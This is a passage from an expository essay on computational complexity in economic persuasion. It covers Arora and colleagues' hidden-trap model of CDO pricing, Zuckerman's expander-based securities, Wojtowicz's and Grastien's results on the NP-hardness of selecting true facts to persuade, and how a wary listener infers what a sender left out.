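The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell which of two ways somebody used to fill in the spreadsheet. In the honest way, each row gets D ticks in random columns. In the planted way, somebody picks m rows and 2n columns at random, places d of each chosen row's ticks within the chosen columns, and adjusts the other rows so that the column totals look normal. (Mathematicians draw the spreadsheet as a graph, with a line for each tick, and the chosen rows and columns form a dense part of it.) The assumption is that, for suitable sizes, no feasible calculation distinguishes the two noticeably better than guessing. Honest and rigged spreadsheets are then computationally indistinguishable,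 like random characters and an encrypted message.

### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues define two quantities.

- The **lemon cost** is the expected payoff of the securities when there are no worthless classes, minus their expected payoff when there are 2n worthless classes and the bank has placed them as badly for the buyers as it can.
- The **cost of complexity** is the highest lemon cost among lists that a feasible buyer cannot tell from random ones, minus the lemon cost of a random list.

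If the bank sells the loans directly, the lemon cost is n, because each of the 2n worthless classes would otherwise be worth one half. If it sells securities instead, the lemon cost depends on the buyer's computing power.

| What the bank sells | Lemon cost if the buyer can rule out a trap | Lemon cost if he cannot | With N/M = 25 and D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n | n in both cases |
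| All-or-nothing securities | n × N/(M√D) | n × √(N/M) | n/8 against 5n |
| Senior tranches | n × N/(MD) | n × √(N/(MD)) | n/400 against n/20 |
| An all-or-nothing security built from all-or-nothing securities | close to 0 | N/4 | needs far more classes |
| A senior tranche of a pool of senior tranches | close to 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) | needs far more classes |

The formulas omit constant factors. For example, the formula for all-or-nothing securities gives n/4, but the derivation has an extra factor of one half, which gives n/8. Under the formulas as written, all-or-nothing securities cut the lemon cost to an eighth for a buyer who can check and multiply it by five for one who cannot.

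Senior tranches are much safer than all-or-nothing securities. A default can cost their holders no more than the loan was worth, so their lemon cost never exceeds n. In this example it is n/20 even with a trap. Arora and colleagues' claim that securities can make the lemon problem worse than it would be without them therefore does not apply to ordinary tranches. They reply that real tranches behave partly like all-or-nothing securities, because even a small loss can lead to a downgrade, a collapse in price or a lawsuit.

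The worst case is a CDO-squared, which repackages a set of all-or-nothing securities into a single one. The bank sets the new security's threshold halfway between the number of failures expected with a trap and the number expected without one, so whether the security pays depends only on whether there is a trap. The lemon cost is N/4, half the total value of the loans.

The figure of 5n holds only under certain conditions, which are given in the fuller 2012 version. The 2011 journal article omits most of them, and the one it gives, n > N/2, must be a misprint, since there would then be more worthless classes than there are classes in total. A bank might have a million classes, 40,000 pools of 10,000 loans each, and n = 4,000, so that up to 0.8 percent of the classes are worthless.

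- N/M must be well above 1 and well below √D. Here it is 25, and √D is 100.
- The share of classes that are worthless must be well below the share of bad loans in a trapped pool. Here these are 0.8 percent and 6 percent.
- n must be well above √N, which is 1,000, and m must be well above √M, which is 200.
- For the trap to stay hidden, (md²/n)² must be well below MD²/N. If d is exactly √D, this allows at most 800 trapped pools.

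All four conditions hold, at least roughly, if d is 100, but 100 bad loans are too few to push a pool past its threshold of 150 defaults above average. Arora and colleagues' proof uses d = 6√D, which is 600. Because the last condition depends on the square of d, the limit on m then falls 36-fold, from 800 pools to about 22, and the cost falls from 5n to about n/7, hardly more than the n/8 of an honest list. Having only 22 pools also violates the third condition. The bank does somewhat better with about 350 bad loans per trapped pool. Such a pool fails about 70 percent of the time, but by the same reckoning the cost is only about 0.3n. Arora and colleagues write that their constants are reasonable and that most of the effects are already significant at sizes in the thousands, which looks optimistic for this result.

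The paper's example for repackaged securities has a similar problem. It sets M = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, n = N^0.8, m = N^0.7 and d = 6√D. Both sides of the fourth condition then grow like N^0.4, and the side that should be much smaller is 1,296 times as large as the other. A smaller trap, with m = N^0.65, meets the condition, but only if there are more than about 10³¹ classes. The theorems are correct about how costs grow, but they do not show that a bank of realistic size could hide an expensive trap.

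### How far to trust the assumption

The planted dense subgraph assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it requires that the problem be hard on nearly every list the bank might produce, not just on the worst ones. People have often confused the two. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains the result by calling the buyer's problem NP-complete, which Boaz Barak, one of Arora's co-authors, corrected in the comments. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* reports the objection that computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice, and answers that the assumption is not about the worst case.

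Nobody has proved the assumption, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. The evidence for it is that known methods fail. A simple method is to count how many classes two pools have in common. In the bank's list above, two honest pools share about 100 classes, give or take 10. Two trapped pools that each draw 600 loans from the same 8,000 bad classes share about 134, which does not expose them, because hundreds of thousands of honest pairs overlap as much by chance. A buyer can also compare each pool with all the others, square the differences from the usual 100 and add them up. This would easily expose 800 trapped pools, but the effect of 22 would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

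Arora and colleagues also tested more powerful methods, including one from a then-unpublished 2009 manuscript, and chose conditions under which all of them fail. Their assumption is almost as strong as those methods allow. A better algorithm would therefore reduce the number of pools a bank could trap and the amount it could gain, but it might not invalidate the result. Barak and two other researchers had already proposed a similar problem as a basis for encryption, though with smaller planted clusters and a second assumption.

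*Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, warns that the assumption could be false and asks computer scientists to study it. A 2019 revision of Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) still calls it plausible. Research on closely related problems has since supported it indirectly by showing that several broad families of algorithms fail in similar conditions, though a new kind of algorithm might still succeed.

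Another commenter on the CITP post, Keith Irwin, objected that Arora and colleagues had not worked out how long the search would take for real securities, and that a buyer might need only an approximate price. The objection about approximate prices is weak, because a feasible estimate good enough to separate rigged lists from honest ones would contradict the assumption that separating them is infeasible. Barak replied to the other objection by admitting that they had not studied actual derivatives thoroughly, but argued that real complications should only make pricing harder. That is true of the hardest portfolios a more complicated model allows, but Irwin's objection is still strong because the portfolios that banks actually sell may be small or regular enough to check.

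### A buyer who expects the trap

The trap deceives a face-value buyer, who assumes that the bank filled the pools at random and so overpays the bank. A wary buyer cannot check for a trap, but he knows that a bank with many bad loans would plant one if it could, so he assumes that it has and pays less.

Arora and colleagues work out the consequences in a version of DeMarzo's model. The bank needs cash, so a dollar's worth of loans is worth only 90 cents to it. Buyers think that between 0 and 20 percent of the classes are worthless, and the true figure is 10 percent. The bank can signal that its loans are better than the worst case by keeping part of each security. DeMarzo's formula gives how much of each security the bank sells and how much it loses because buyers know less than it does.

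| Situation | Share sold | Bank's loss, as a percentage of what the loans would be worth if every class were good |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | 31% | 6.23% |
| One senior tranche of everything | 100% | 1% |
| Many all-or-nothing securities, buyer can check | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many all-or-nothing securities, buyer cannot check | 6% | 8.54% |
| No sale | 0% | 9% |

The figures for many securities depend on price ranges that Arora and colleagues chose for illustration, with the securities worth 75 to 76 percent of the maximum if the buyer can check and 60 to 80 percent if he cannot. Still, the direction of the result is clear. The buyer who cannot check is not deceived, because the price he pays is right on average. He is calibrated, so the belief limit holds. The loss falls on the bank, which keeps nearly all of the loans that it needed to sell. An honest bank suffers as much as a dishonest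 one would, like the owner of a good car in Akerlof's model. *Complex Financial Products* similarly states that either sellers fool buyers or buyers know not to trust sellers. The commentary adds that buyers and rating agencies may not be aware of their own computational limits, in which case they would behave like the face-value buyer.

Arora and colleagues assume that the bank offers every security on the same terms and keeps the same share of each, but it might have a better way to signal its honesty. They find that neither giving away one group of securities nor keeping different shares of two groups helps. They believe that equal terms are best for the bank but have not proved it.

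### Proving that there is no trap

If an honest bank could prove that its list contains no trap, unravelling would protect it, because buyers would assume the worst about any bank that offered no proof. Anyone who knows where a trap is can prove it exists by pointing to its rows and columns. But, as with the seating plans, nobody knows a short proof that always works when there is no trap, so an honest bank may be unable to prove its honesty even after disclosing everything about the pools. Irwin suggested that the bank could attach a certificate to its list. Barak replied that for some sizes, and in the worst case, no such certificate exists unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers believe. A bank with enough computing power might still convince a buyer by answering a series of questions.

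Buyers could instead wait for the defaults. In the simplest model this works, because every loan in a worthless class defaults and hardly any good class does as badly. Once buyers know which classes were worthless, they can check whether the bank packed them together, and the contract could impose a large fine if it did.

The bank can avoid this if good and bad loans are harder to tell apart. Suppose the default rate ranges from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones. Bad loans still default more often on average, 65 percent of the time against 50, but half of the good classes look like bad ones. If the threshold is also close enough to the average for many honest pools to fail, the failed pools do not reveal the trap. Arora and colleagues prove that finding the trap can remain infeasible even after the defaults. The proof requires a further assumption and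 a slightly different way of generating the list, in which buyers may be able to tell that something is wrong but still cannot locate the trap.

A buyer who cannot prove tampering can still keep records, and if he buys from the same bank every year and its securities keep failing more often than they should, he can offer less for them. The listener in Jain and Perchet's model responds similarly to a forecaster with a poor record. This doesn't help someone who buys once, or a court that needs evidence against a particular bank.

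The same difficulty makes the theory hard to test. In the 2011 article, Arora and colleagues say that finding the cost of complexity in historical data may prove difficult, especially since the market was not transparent. Their theorem is about a model and does not show that anybody hid bad loans in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. They think the usual explanation of the crisis, faulty pricing models, is probably correct. They mention the Securities and Exchange Commission's allegation that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a security called Abacus help choose its mortgages. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion on it. But the complaint was that the buyers did not know about the investor's role, which can be explained without an intractable search problem. Rating agencies also used simple simulations, which would have missed even traps that better methods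 could find. Zuckerman notes that a mortgage usually belongs to only one pool. Unless similar mortgages count as the same asset, the overlap between pools that the model needs is more common among securities built on credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure against a borrower's default.

### Securities that are hard to rig

Since buyers cannot search for the trap, several researchers have tried to design securities in which no trap would work. Arora and colleagues describe two such designs in their 2009 draft, but the 2012 version leaves the subject to a future paper.

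One security pays out if the number of loans that repay is odd. As long as a few loans are still uncertain, the result is close to a coin toss, however many of the others the bank has fixed. To influence the payoff, the bank must fill nearly the whole pool with bad loans, and such pools are easy to spot. However, an extra default can turn a losing security into a winning one, which no investor would want. A bank that could influence the last loan to be settled could also decide the outcome.

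The other design divides the loans into groups of three and counts a group as repaid if most of its loans are repaid. It then combines the results in threes by the same rule until one remains, which takes eight rounds for 6,561 loans. An ordinary threshold on a pool of this size is vulnerable to a few multiples of 81 bad loans, but in this design 81 bad loans can raise the chance of failure only from 50 to at most 66 percent. The bank needs at least 256 bad loans to control the result completely. A cluster that large can be detected after the defaults, though not necessarily before the sale. In the model, good loans repay half the time and both designs also pay only half the time, so neither would suit an investor looking for a safe senior tranche.

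Zuckerman keeps the securities the same but restricts how the bank fills the pools, by prescribing the spreadsheet in advance with every tick already in place. The bank still decides which class goes in which column, and the buyer only has to check that the bank used the right spreadsheet. Randomizing the list in public is not enough, because a bank that has to derive its random numbers from, say, the current time can try many times until it gets a list it likes.

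This works because it is feasible to build a spreadsheet without dense spots, even though checking an arbitrary one for them seems infeasible. Zuckerman uses a known construction called an expander graph. Whichever small set of columns the bank picks for its bad classes, nearly all the ticks in those columns fall in rows that contain no other bad class. The number of pools with no bad loans, and the number with exactly one, are therefore almost the same wherever the bank puts them. If each class appears in k pools and at most s ticks per bad class fall in rows with another bad class, moving the bad classes around changes the value of a tranche by no more than s/k of the obvious upper limit. The buyer has a proof of this, so he doesn't have to trust the bank or assume that any problem is computationally hard. The result covers every kind of tranche and, unlike Arora and colleagues' simple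 model, allows loans to default together from a common cause such as a recession.

The guarantee holds only if each class appears in just a few pools and there are so few bad classes that the average pool contains less than one bad loan. In the bank's list above, an average pool contains up to 80 bad loans. The explicit construction has even stricter requirements. If each class appears in 400 pools, as in that list, Zuckerman's bound protects against no bad classes at all unless there are more than about 1.3 million pools, and the bank has 40,000. Zuckerman lists denser spreadsheets as an open problem. A regulator could require a prescribed spreadsheet, or a bank might adopt one to attract wary buyers, but nobody has yet shown how to build one with a proven guarantee for a bank of this size.

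## Choosing which true facts to report

Most senders, such as lawyers, campaign managers and scientists writing up results, do not control the facts but can choose which ones to mention. Often nobody objects to this. For example, an employer who asks for no more than three letters of recommendation expects the applicant to pick the best ones.

The letters are an example from the economist Zachary Wojtowicz, who turns this kind of selection into a yes-or-no problem in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* and calls it informational persuasion. The problem starts with a list of possible worlds and their probabilities, a target claim that holds in some of those worlds, a set of facts and a threshold. Each fact rules out some worlds. The listener strikes out every world that the reported facts rule out, and his credence in the claim becomes

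(probability of the surviving worlds where the claim is true) ÷ (probability of all the surviving worlds).

Can the sender pick a subset of the facts that raises the listener's credence to the threshold, if the listener takes the reported facts at face value?

Wojtowicz also considers storytelling, in which all the facts may be public and a politician persuades by supplying a story about which of them matter. He states that this problem is equivalent to selecting facts but gives no argument, and his formal version of storytelling uses the probability of the story given the claim when it should use the probability of the claim given the story. It is therefore safer to read his theorem as a result about selecting facts.

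### Eight suspects and three findings

Somebody has burgled a house, and eight suspects are equally likely to have done it. Suspects 1 and 2 are brothers, and an investigator wants her client to believe that the burglar is one of them. Each suspect corresponds to one possible world, so the claim has a prior of 2/8, or 25 percent. The investigator can report any of three findings that is true of the burglar:

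- F1, the burglar is tall, which fits suspects 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- F2, the burglar is left-handed, which fits suspects 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- F3, the burglar has a beard, which fits suspects 3, 4, 6 and 8.

Suppose suspect 3 did it, so all three findings hold. If the investigator reports only F1 and F2, suspects 1, 2 and 3 remain, and the client gives the claim a credence of 2/3. If she also reports the beard, only suspect 3 remains and the client's credence falls to 0, so she leaves out the beard.

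| World | Claim | Findings that hold | Best report | Credence after the best report | Credence if she reports everything that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | F1, F2 | F1, F2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | true | F1, F2 | F1, F2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | false | F1, F2, F3 | F1, F2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | false | F1, F3 | F1 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 5 | false | F1 | F1 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | false | F2, F3 | F2 | 2/5 | 0 |
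| 7 | false | F2 | F2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 8 | false | F3 | nothing | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Correct posteriors would average 0.25. The investigator's best reports are all true, but they raise the client's average credence to nearly twice that. His credence reaches 0.4 in seven of the eight worlds, while the belief limit, 0.25/0.4, allows at most five. It reaches 0.4 in five of the six worlds where the claim is false, while the limit for false claims allows at most three.

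Nearly all of the excess comes from selection. If the investigator always reported every finding that held, the average would be only 0.27. That is still slightly above the prior, because the client doesn't conclude that there is no beard when the investigator doesn't mention one.

The client goes wrong only at the lower of the two levels. He reaches 2/3 in three worlds, exactly as many as the limit allows, and a brother did it in two of them. He reaches 2/5 in four worlds, and a brother did it in none of them. A wary client who heard only that the burglar was tall would ask why the investigator had told him nothing more.

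### Why the best selection can be hard to find

Three findings allow eight possible reports, and the investigator can try them all. Sixty findings allow about 10¹⁸. The problem is hard because there are so many possible reports and the facts interact. The number of options alone would not make it hard, as the example of the adviser with twenty stocks showed. Suppose the investigator had two other findings: the burglar drives, which fits suspects 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the burglar works nights, which fits suspects 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Either finding alone lowers the client's credence in the claim from 1/4 to 1/5. Together they leave suspects 1, 5 and 6 and raise it to 1/3. An investigator who considered her findings one at a time and kept only those that helped would leave out both.

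Wojtowicz claims that informational persuasion is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. It belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed selection of facts by striking out the worlds it rules out and doing the division, as long as the list of worlds is short enough to go through.

For the first part he uses exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard. For example, a manager might need exactly one worker on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each worker offers a fixed set of days, and she has to take all of a worker's days or none. The problem is to decide whether any choice of workers meets her need. If there are only three workers, and one offers Monday and Tuesday, another Tuesday and Wednesday, and the third Monday and Wednesday, no choice does, because each worker covers two days and three is an odd number.

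Wojtowicz rewrites such puzzles as persuasion problems, with one fact for each worker and a listener who must become certain of the claim. If every rewritten puzzle had the same answer as the original, a fast method for persuasion would also solve exact cover quickly. But Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that the answers can differ. In Wojtowicz's version, a group of facts makes the listener certain if the corresponding workers together cover every day and no day is shared by all of them. Exact cover requires that no two of the chosen workers share a day. The three workers above together cover every day, and no day is shared by all three, so reporting all three facts makes the listener certain. The persuasion problem therefore has a solution, although the manager's puzzle has none.

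No other rewriting would have worked at that threshold, because the problem is easy when the sender wants the listener to be certain. A fact can rule out possible worlds but never restore them. So if some selection of facts rules out every world where the claim is false, reporting all the facts does too. The sender only has to report everything and check whether the listener is certain. A proof that this problem is NP-hard would have shown that P equals NP, which Grastien does not believe the note has done. Because true facts never rule out the real world, a truthful sender can make a face-value listener certain only of true claims.

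Below certainty, reporting everything can backfire, because extra facts may strike out worlds where the claim is true. Grastien's repaired proof uses this. Give the manager a fourth worker, who offers only Wednesday. She can now solve the puzzle by hiring him and the worker who offers Monday and Tuesday. The persuasion problem that corresponds to it has four kinds of world:

- one world where the claim is true and one where it is false, each with probability 1/3, which no fact rules out;
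- a "day world" for each of the three days, where the claim is false;
- an "offer world" for each day that each worker offers, seven in all, where the claim is true.

Reporting a worker's fact rules out his offer worlds and the day worlds for his days. Each day world is twice as probable as all the offer worlds combined. The sender therefore wants first to rule out every day world, which means covering every day, and then to keep as many offer worlds as she can, which means covering no day twice.

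| Facts reported | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 56/147 = 38.1% |
| Monday–Tuesday worker | 54/117 = 46.2% |
| All four workers | 49/98 = 50.0% |
| Monday–Tuesday and Tuesday–Wednesday workers | 52/101 = 51.5% |
| Monday–Tuesday and Wednesday workers | 53/102 = 52.0% |

Grastien sets the threshold at 53/102 and proves that any selection reaching it is an exact cover. The note omits the converse, which follows in one line because an exact cover always removes every day world and exactly one offer world per day, giving 53/102. Informational persuasion is therefore NP-hard, as Wojtowicz said, though for a different reason.

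Wojtowicz does not appear to have published a direct reply. He posted a revised version of *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* in September 2025, after Grastien's note, and its abstract still claims NP-hardness. The version in the 2024 conference proceedings contains the faulty proof, and the conference's page for the paper had no correction as of May 2026.

Grastien's problems are hard only for a sender who needs the very best selection of facts. If there are n days, reporting every fact brings the listener to 50 percent, and no selection can beat that by more than 1/(8n + 6). For 100 days, this is about an eighth of a percentage point.

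In other cases, even coming close to the best selection is hard, and the guest list from earlier gives an example. Suppose each guest has one fact and one world where the claim is true, and each quarrel has a very probable world where the claim is false. Reporting a guest's fact rules out his own world and the worlds of all his quarrels. The real world is a further one where the claim is false, and no report rules it out. The listener's credence stays low if any quarrel's world survives, so the sender has to rule them all out. This means that no two of the guests she leaves unmentioned can be enemies, and the more of these guests there are, the higher the credence. But finding even very roughly the largest group without a quarrel is NP-hard. So, with suitable probabilities, no feasible method can always find a selection that gives even 1 percent credence whenever one exists that gives 99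 percent, unless P equals NP.

### Planning for a listener who updates correctly

In Wojtowicz's model, the sender sees her facts before choosing which to report, and her listener is credulous. Several other groups have studied how hard it is for a sender to choose which facts to report when her listeners apply Bayes' rule correctly and know her strategy.

A sender who faces one listener and can commit to a rule in advance, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, can find her best rule by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program needs a variable for every combination of a state and an action, so it becomes enormous when a state combines many separate things, such as the fortunes of twenty stocks. Dughmi and Xu showed that computing the adviser's best payoff when the odds differ is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting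 the solutions of any problem in NP. An example of such counting is finding the number of possible seating plans when even finding one plan may be infeasible.

Coming close to the best payoff is much easier. Dughmi and Xu's adviser draws a random sample of possible states, solves the linear program for that sample and recommends a stock based on the solution. With enough computing, she can get as close to her best payoff as she likes, provided that the investor will follow advice that is very slightly worse for him than his best option. A sender who learns the odds only by sampling needs this concession to come close to her best payoff. When all the stocks have the same odds, a simpler rule, which sends a separate signal about each stock, guarantees her about 63 percent of the best payoff.

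The sender's calculation can be harder when listeners are somewhat careless. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, let the listener choose any action that is nearly as good for him as the best one. The sender can then no longer use the standard shortcut of simply recommending an action without risking a loss. They still find fast exact methods when there are few states or few actions.

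These senders can send any signal they like. The sender in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) is closer to someone choosing which true facts to report. In each state, she has certain pieces of evidence, such as grades or test scores, which she can show or withhold but cannot forge. She wants the listener to say yes, and he wants to say yes only when that is right. If she commits to a rule for showing evidence, then unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee her any fixed fraction of the best result, and the fraction it can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of states. The hard part is deciding which pieces of evidence should get a yes.

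The difficulty disappears if one message is available in every state, as silence usually is. Suppose the prosecutor from earlier has evidence that would clear each innocent defendant. In every 100 cases, he commits to staying silent about the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and to showing his evidence about the other 40. The judge convicts whenever the prosecutor is silent, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions, as he did with his best inquiry. If he could not commit, he would stay silent about all 100, and the judge, expecting this, would acquit everybody. Hoefer and colleagues prove that committing can improve a sender's result by an arbitrarily large factor. They also show that the outcome without commitment is easy to compute.

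The opposite holds for cheap talk, in which the sender may say anything, true or false, and cannot commit. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, prove that it is NP-hard for her to find an equilibrium close to her best one. Commitment would make her problem easy by turning it back into a linear program. Even without commitment, the problem is easy if the number of states is fixed or the listener has only two possible actions, whereas choosing which evidence to report is hard even with two actions.

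### One message for a crowd

A sender with many listeners has an extra way to gain. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) illustrates this with an election. A candidate's position is equally likely to be A, B or C, and each of the three voters wants a different one. A voter values the candidate at +1 if the candidate holds the voter's preferred position and −1 otherwise, and values the rival at −1/4. If the voters hear nothing, each expects a value of −1/3 from the candidate and so votes for the rival. If they learn the candidate's position, only one votes for the candidate.

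The campaign knows the candidate's position and truthfully announces one of the two positions that the candidate does not hold, chosen at random. When the voters hear "not A", those who want B and C each see an even chance of getting the position they want. They expect a payoff of 0 and vote for the candidate, who wins by two votes to one. The same happens whatever the position is, so the candidate always wins, although a fully informed electorate would always choose the rival.

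Every voter here is calibrated. Each voter's credence that the candidate shares his view rises from 1/3 to 1/2 two times in three, the most the belief limit allows. The limit applies to each listener separately, so it doesn't restrict how the sender divides her successes among them. A campaign that needs two votes can therefore persuade exactly two of the three voters every time.

Castiglioni and colleagues show that with many voters and many possible positions, finding even an approximately best announcement takes at least quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to the power log n for a problem of size n. For a problem of size 1,000, this is something like 10³⁰ steps. The bound holds even if voters will follow slightly bad advice. It depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. They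 also give a method that takes about this long, so the bound is close to exact.

Earlier research found that public messages are harder to compute than private ones in most of the models studied. A television campaign has to find one message that works on a whole electorate, while a chatbot that talks to each voter separately can choose a different message for each.

### What more computing power gives the sender

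Wojtowicz bases his main conclusion on the difference between finding a persuasive selection of facts and adopting it. If a selection is hard to find but easy to check, that helps explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people. It may also explain why people accept a lawyer's account of facts they already had, since they can follow the account but could not have found it themselves. AI systems that are good at searching for such selections would make persuasion easier.

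Extra computing power therefore helps the sender when the listener is a face-value listener. It doesn't help the listener, because he already does his whole calculation correctly. In the burglary example, 2/3 is the right answer to the question the client asks, and a machine a million times as powerful would give him the same number. He can easily check that the facts are true and that they lead to the stated odds, but he has no similarly easy way to check whether the investigator left out something important. Even his own calculation is easy only if the list of possible worlds is short, and if the worlds differ in 40 yes-or-no respects, there are about a trillion of them.

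Every extra fact doubles the number of possible selections, so a sender who tries them all can handle only about ten more facts with a computer 1,000 times as fast. If P differs from NP, no AI system, however capable, has a fast method that always finds the best selection. In the guest-list problems, this difficulty could stop even a strong sender from persuading anyone of anything.

The difficulty of computing the best selection of facts does not reliably restrain a sender, because she can drop a claim that turns out to be a hard case and push another. She also seldom needs the best selection. Limiting the number of facts she may report, the usual way to restrict selection, makes the search easy. An applicant who may submit three letters from 1,000 possible referees has about 166 million sets to choose from, which a computer can go through. With any fixed limit, the search grows only polynomially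 with the number of available facts. Milgrom's buyer can take in only so many facts, which makes the salesman's computing problem feasible in the same way.

Wojtowicz himself points out that cherry-picking is often easy. His example is a set of measurements that vary around an unknown average according to a bell curve, with a sender who wants the listener to think the average is high. Suppose a company has run 20 equally large trials of a useless drug, so the results are pure noise around zero. It could report more than a million different selections of trials, but for any given number of trials, the best selection is the ones with the highest results. The company therefore only has to sort the trials and compare 20 selections. The best six typically give a combined result that chance would produce about one time in 300 if they were the only trials. Anybody with a spreadsheet can do this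 in a few minutes, and a listener who takes the six trials at face value will probably believe the drug works.

Better search should matter most between these extremes, when a sender has many facts that interact and no simple way to rank them. A lawsuit with thousands of documents might be such a case. Neither Wojtowicz nor Grastien estimates how often real selection problems are hard, and this cannot be determined from the theorems.

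An opposing lawyer can also use a better search method. She wants to lower the listener's credence, so she faces the same kind of problem with the claim reversed. Her job may be easier, because revealing one omitted fact can be enough. When suspect 3 is the burglar, mentioning the beard lowers the listener's credence from 2/3 to 0. When suspect 5 is the burglar, the only true finding is that he is tall, so an opponent has nothing to add and the credence stays at 2/5.

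## Working out what was left out

The client in the burglary example goes wrong because he never considers what the investigator would have told him if somebody else had committed the burglary. Suppose he now does. He knows which findings fit which suspects, and that the investigator picks whatever report makes the brothers look guiltiest to someone who takes it at face value.

If the client hears only that the burglar is tall, he is left with five suspects. If the burglar were suspect 1, 2 or 3, the investigator would also have mentioned the burglar's left-handedness, because it raises a face-value listener's credence. The burglar must therefore be suspect 4 or 5. Neither is a brother, so the client's credence falls to 0.

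| Report | Suspects who would lead to it | Credence at face value | Credence of a wary client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and left-handed | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tall | 4, 5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Left-handed | 6, 7 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Nothing | 8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average over the eight suspects | | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The client's average credence equals the prior again, so the belief limit holds. His credence reaches 2/3 in three of the eight worlds, which is as often as the limit allows. The investigator can't exceed the limit by changing her reports, because every report she doesn't already use mentions the beard, and neither brother has one.

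The client still suspects the brothers when suspect 3 did it. He could tell them apart if the investigator could show that the burglar has no beard, but she can only show that he has one. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) includes this limit in its model, where a speaker who can prove a fact when it is true may be unable to prove that it is false when it is not.

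The client's reasoning also assumes that the investigator checked everything. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody checked which hand the burglar uses. Then the client would also hear only "tall" half of the time if the burglar were suspect 1, 2 or 3, and the client's credence on hearing it should be 2/7, or 29 percent, instead of 0.

### What the quick check leaves out

To read the report correctly, the client had to work out which report the investigator would choose in every world. With three findings, the client has to calculate the face-value credence of eight reports and then pick the best one available in each world. With 40 findings, a world in which they all hold allows about 1.1 trillion reports. Checking them at a million a second would take almost 13 days.

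*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* gives a quick way to check that a selection of facts is persuasive, but the check ignores how the sender chose those facts. For the report "tall", it confirms a credence of 2/5 when the correct credence is 0. Wojtowicz's claim that such selections are easy to check therefore applies only to listeners who take the report at face value.

A wary listener has to check, for each world the report leaves possible, whether the sender had a better report there. He can rule a world out by finding one better report, but to keep it he has to establish that none exists, and such claims, like "there is no seating plan", may have no short proof.

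No published theorem seems to cover this particular calculation, but a small addition to Grastien's version of the manager's puzzle gives an argument that it is NP-hard. In that version each worker is a fact, and the sender gets the highest credence only if some choice of workers covers every day exactly once. All the workers' facts hold in one world, W, where the claim is false. The addition is a fact G, which holds only in W and in a new world V, where the claim is true and no worker's fact holds. The probability of V is chosen so that G alone persuades a face-value listener slightly less than an exact cover would and slightly more than any other selection of workers. For the four workers from earlier, the credences are 51.7 percent for G, 52.0 for the exact cover and 51.5 for the next best selection. Another new world, where the claim is false and no fact holds, makes silence a poor choice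 for the sender. Reporting G together with a worker's fact would leave only W, where the claim is false.

A wary listener who hears only G must be in V or W. If the manager's puzzle has a solution, the sender in W would have reported the exact cover, so he must be in V and the claim is certainly true. If the puzzle has no solution, she would have reported G in both worlds, so the claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false. The listener has to solve the puzzle to know whether his credence should be 100 percent or about 52 percent.

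This assumes the sender can solve the problem herself. If her computer is no better than the listener's and he knows her method, he can run it for each world to see what she would have reported. This takes him as much work as she did, multiplied by the number of worlds, which is feasible if there are few worlds. He can't do this if she has much more computing power or uses a method he doesn't know.

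A sender who expects a wary listener may also change what she reports, so the listener has to find a pair of strategies, hers and his, that are each the best response to the other. Hoefer and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for the case where he only has to say yes or no. However, it goes through the possible reports one by one, and with 40 findings there are about a trillion of them.

Even a very short list can leave the answer open. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a television producer who wants a guest with definite views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 20 percent each, a pretender who can sound like either with probability 30 percent, or someone who knows nothing and can only keep quiet, also 30 percent. The candidate talks like a dove. Taken at face value, he is a real dove with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, so the producer turns him away. But if pretenders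 sound like hawks half of the time, the probability is 4/7, and if they always sound like hawks, it is 100 percent. In both cases the face-value producer trusts the candidate too little. The right credence depends on how pretenders behave, which the producer cannot find out by computing.

Economic models usually ignore the computation needed to infer what was left out. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), for example, the receiver uses Bayes' rule "whenever possible". That condition excludes only messages that should never occur, so the model makes no allowance for messages that are too hard to interpret.

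### How hard inference is without a clever sender

The nearest published theorems concern people who don't deliberately hide anything. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, study a group where each person gets a private clue about which of two states is true. In each round, people announce to their neighbours which state they now think more likely. The first announcements reveal the clues, and in the next round each listener adds his neighbours' clues to his own. From then on, the announcements also reflect clues from people the listener can't hear, and he has to work out what those clues might have been. This inference is NP-hard as early as the third announcement.

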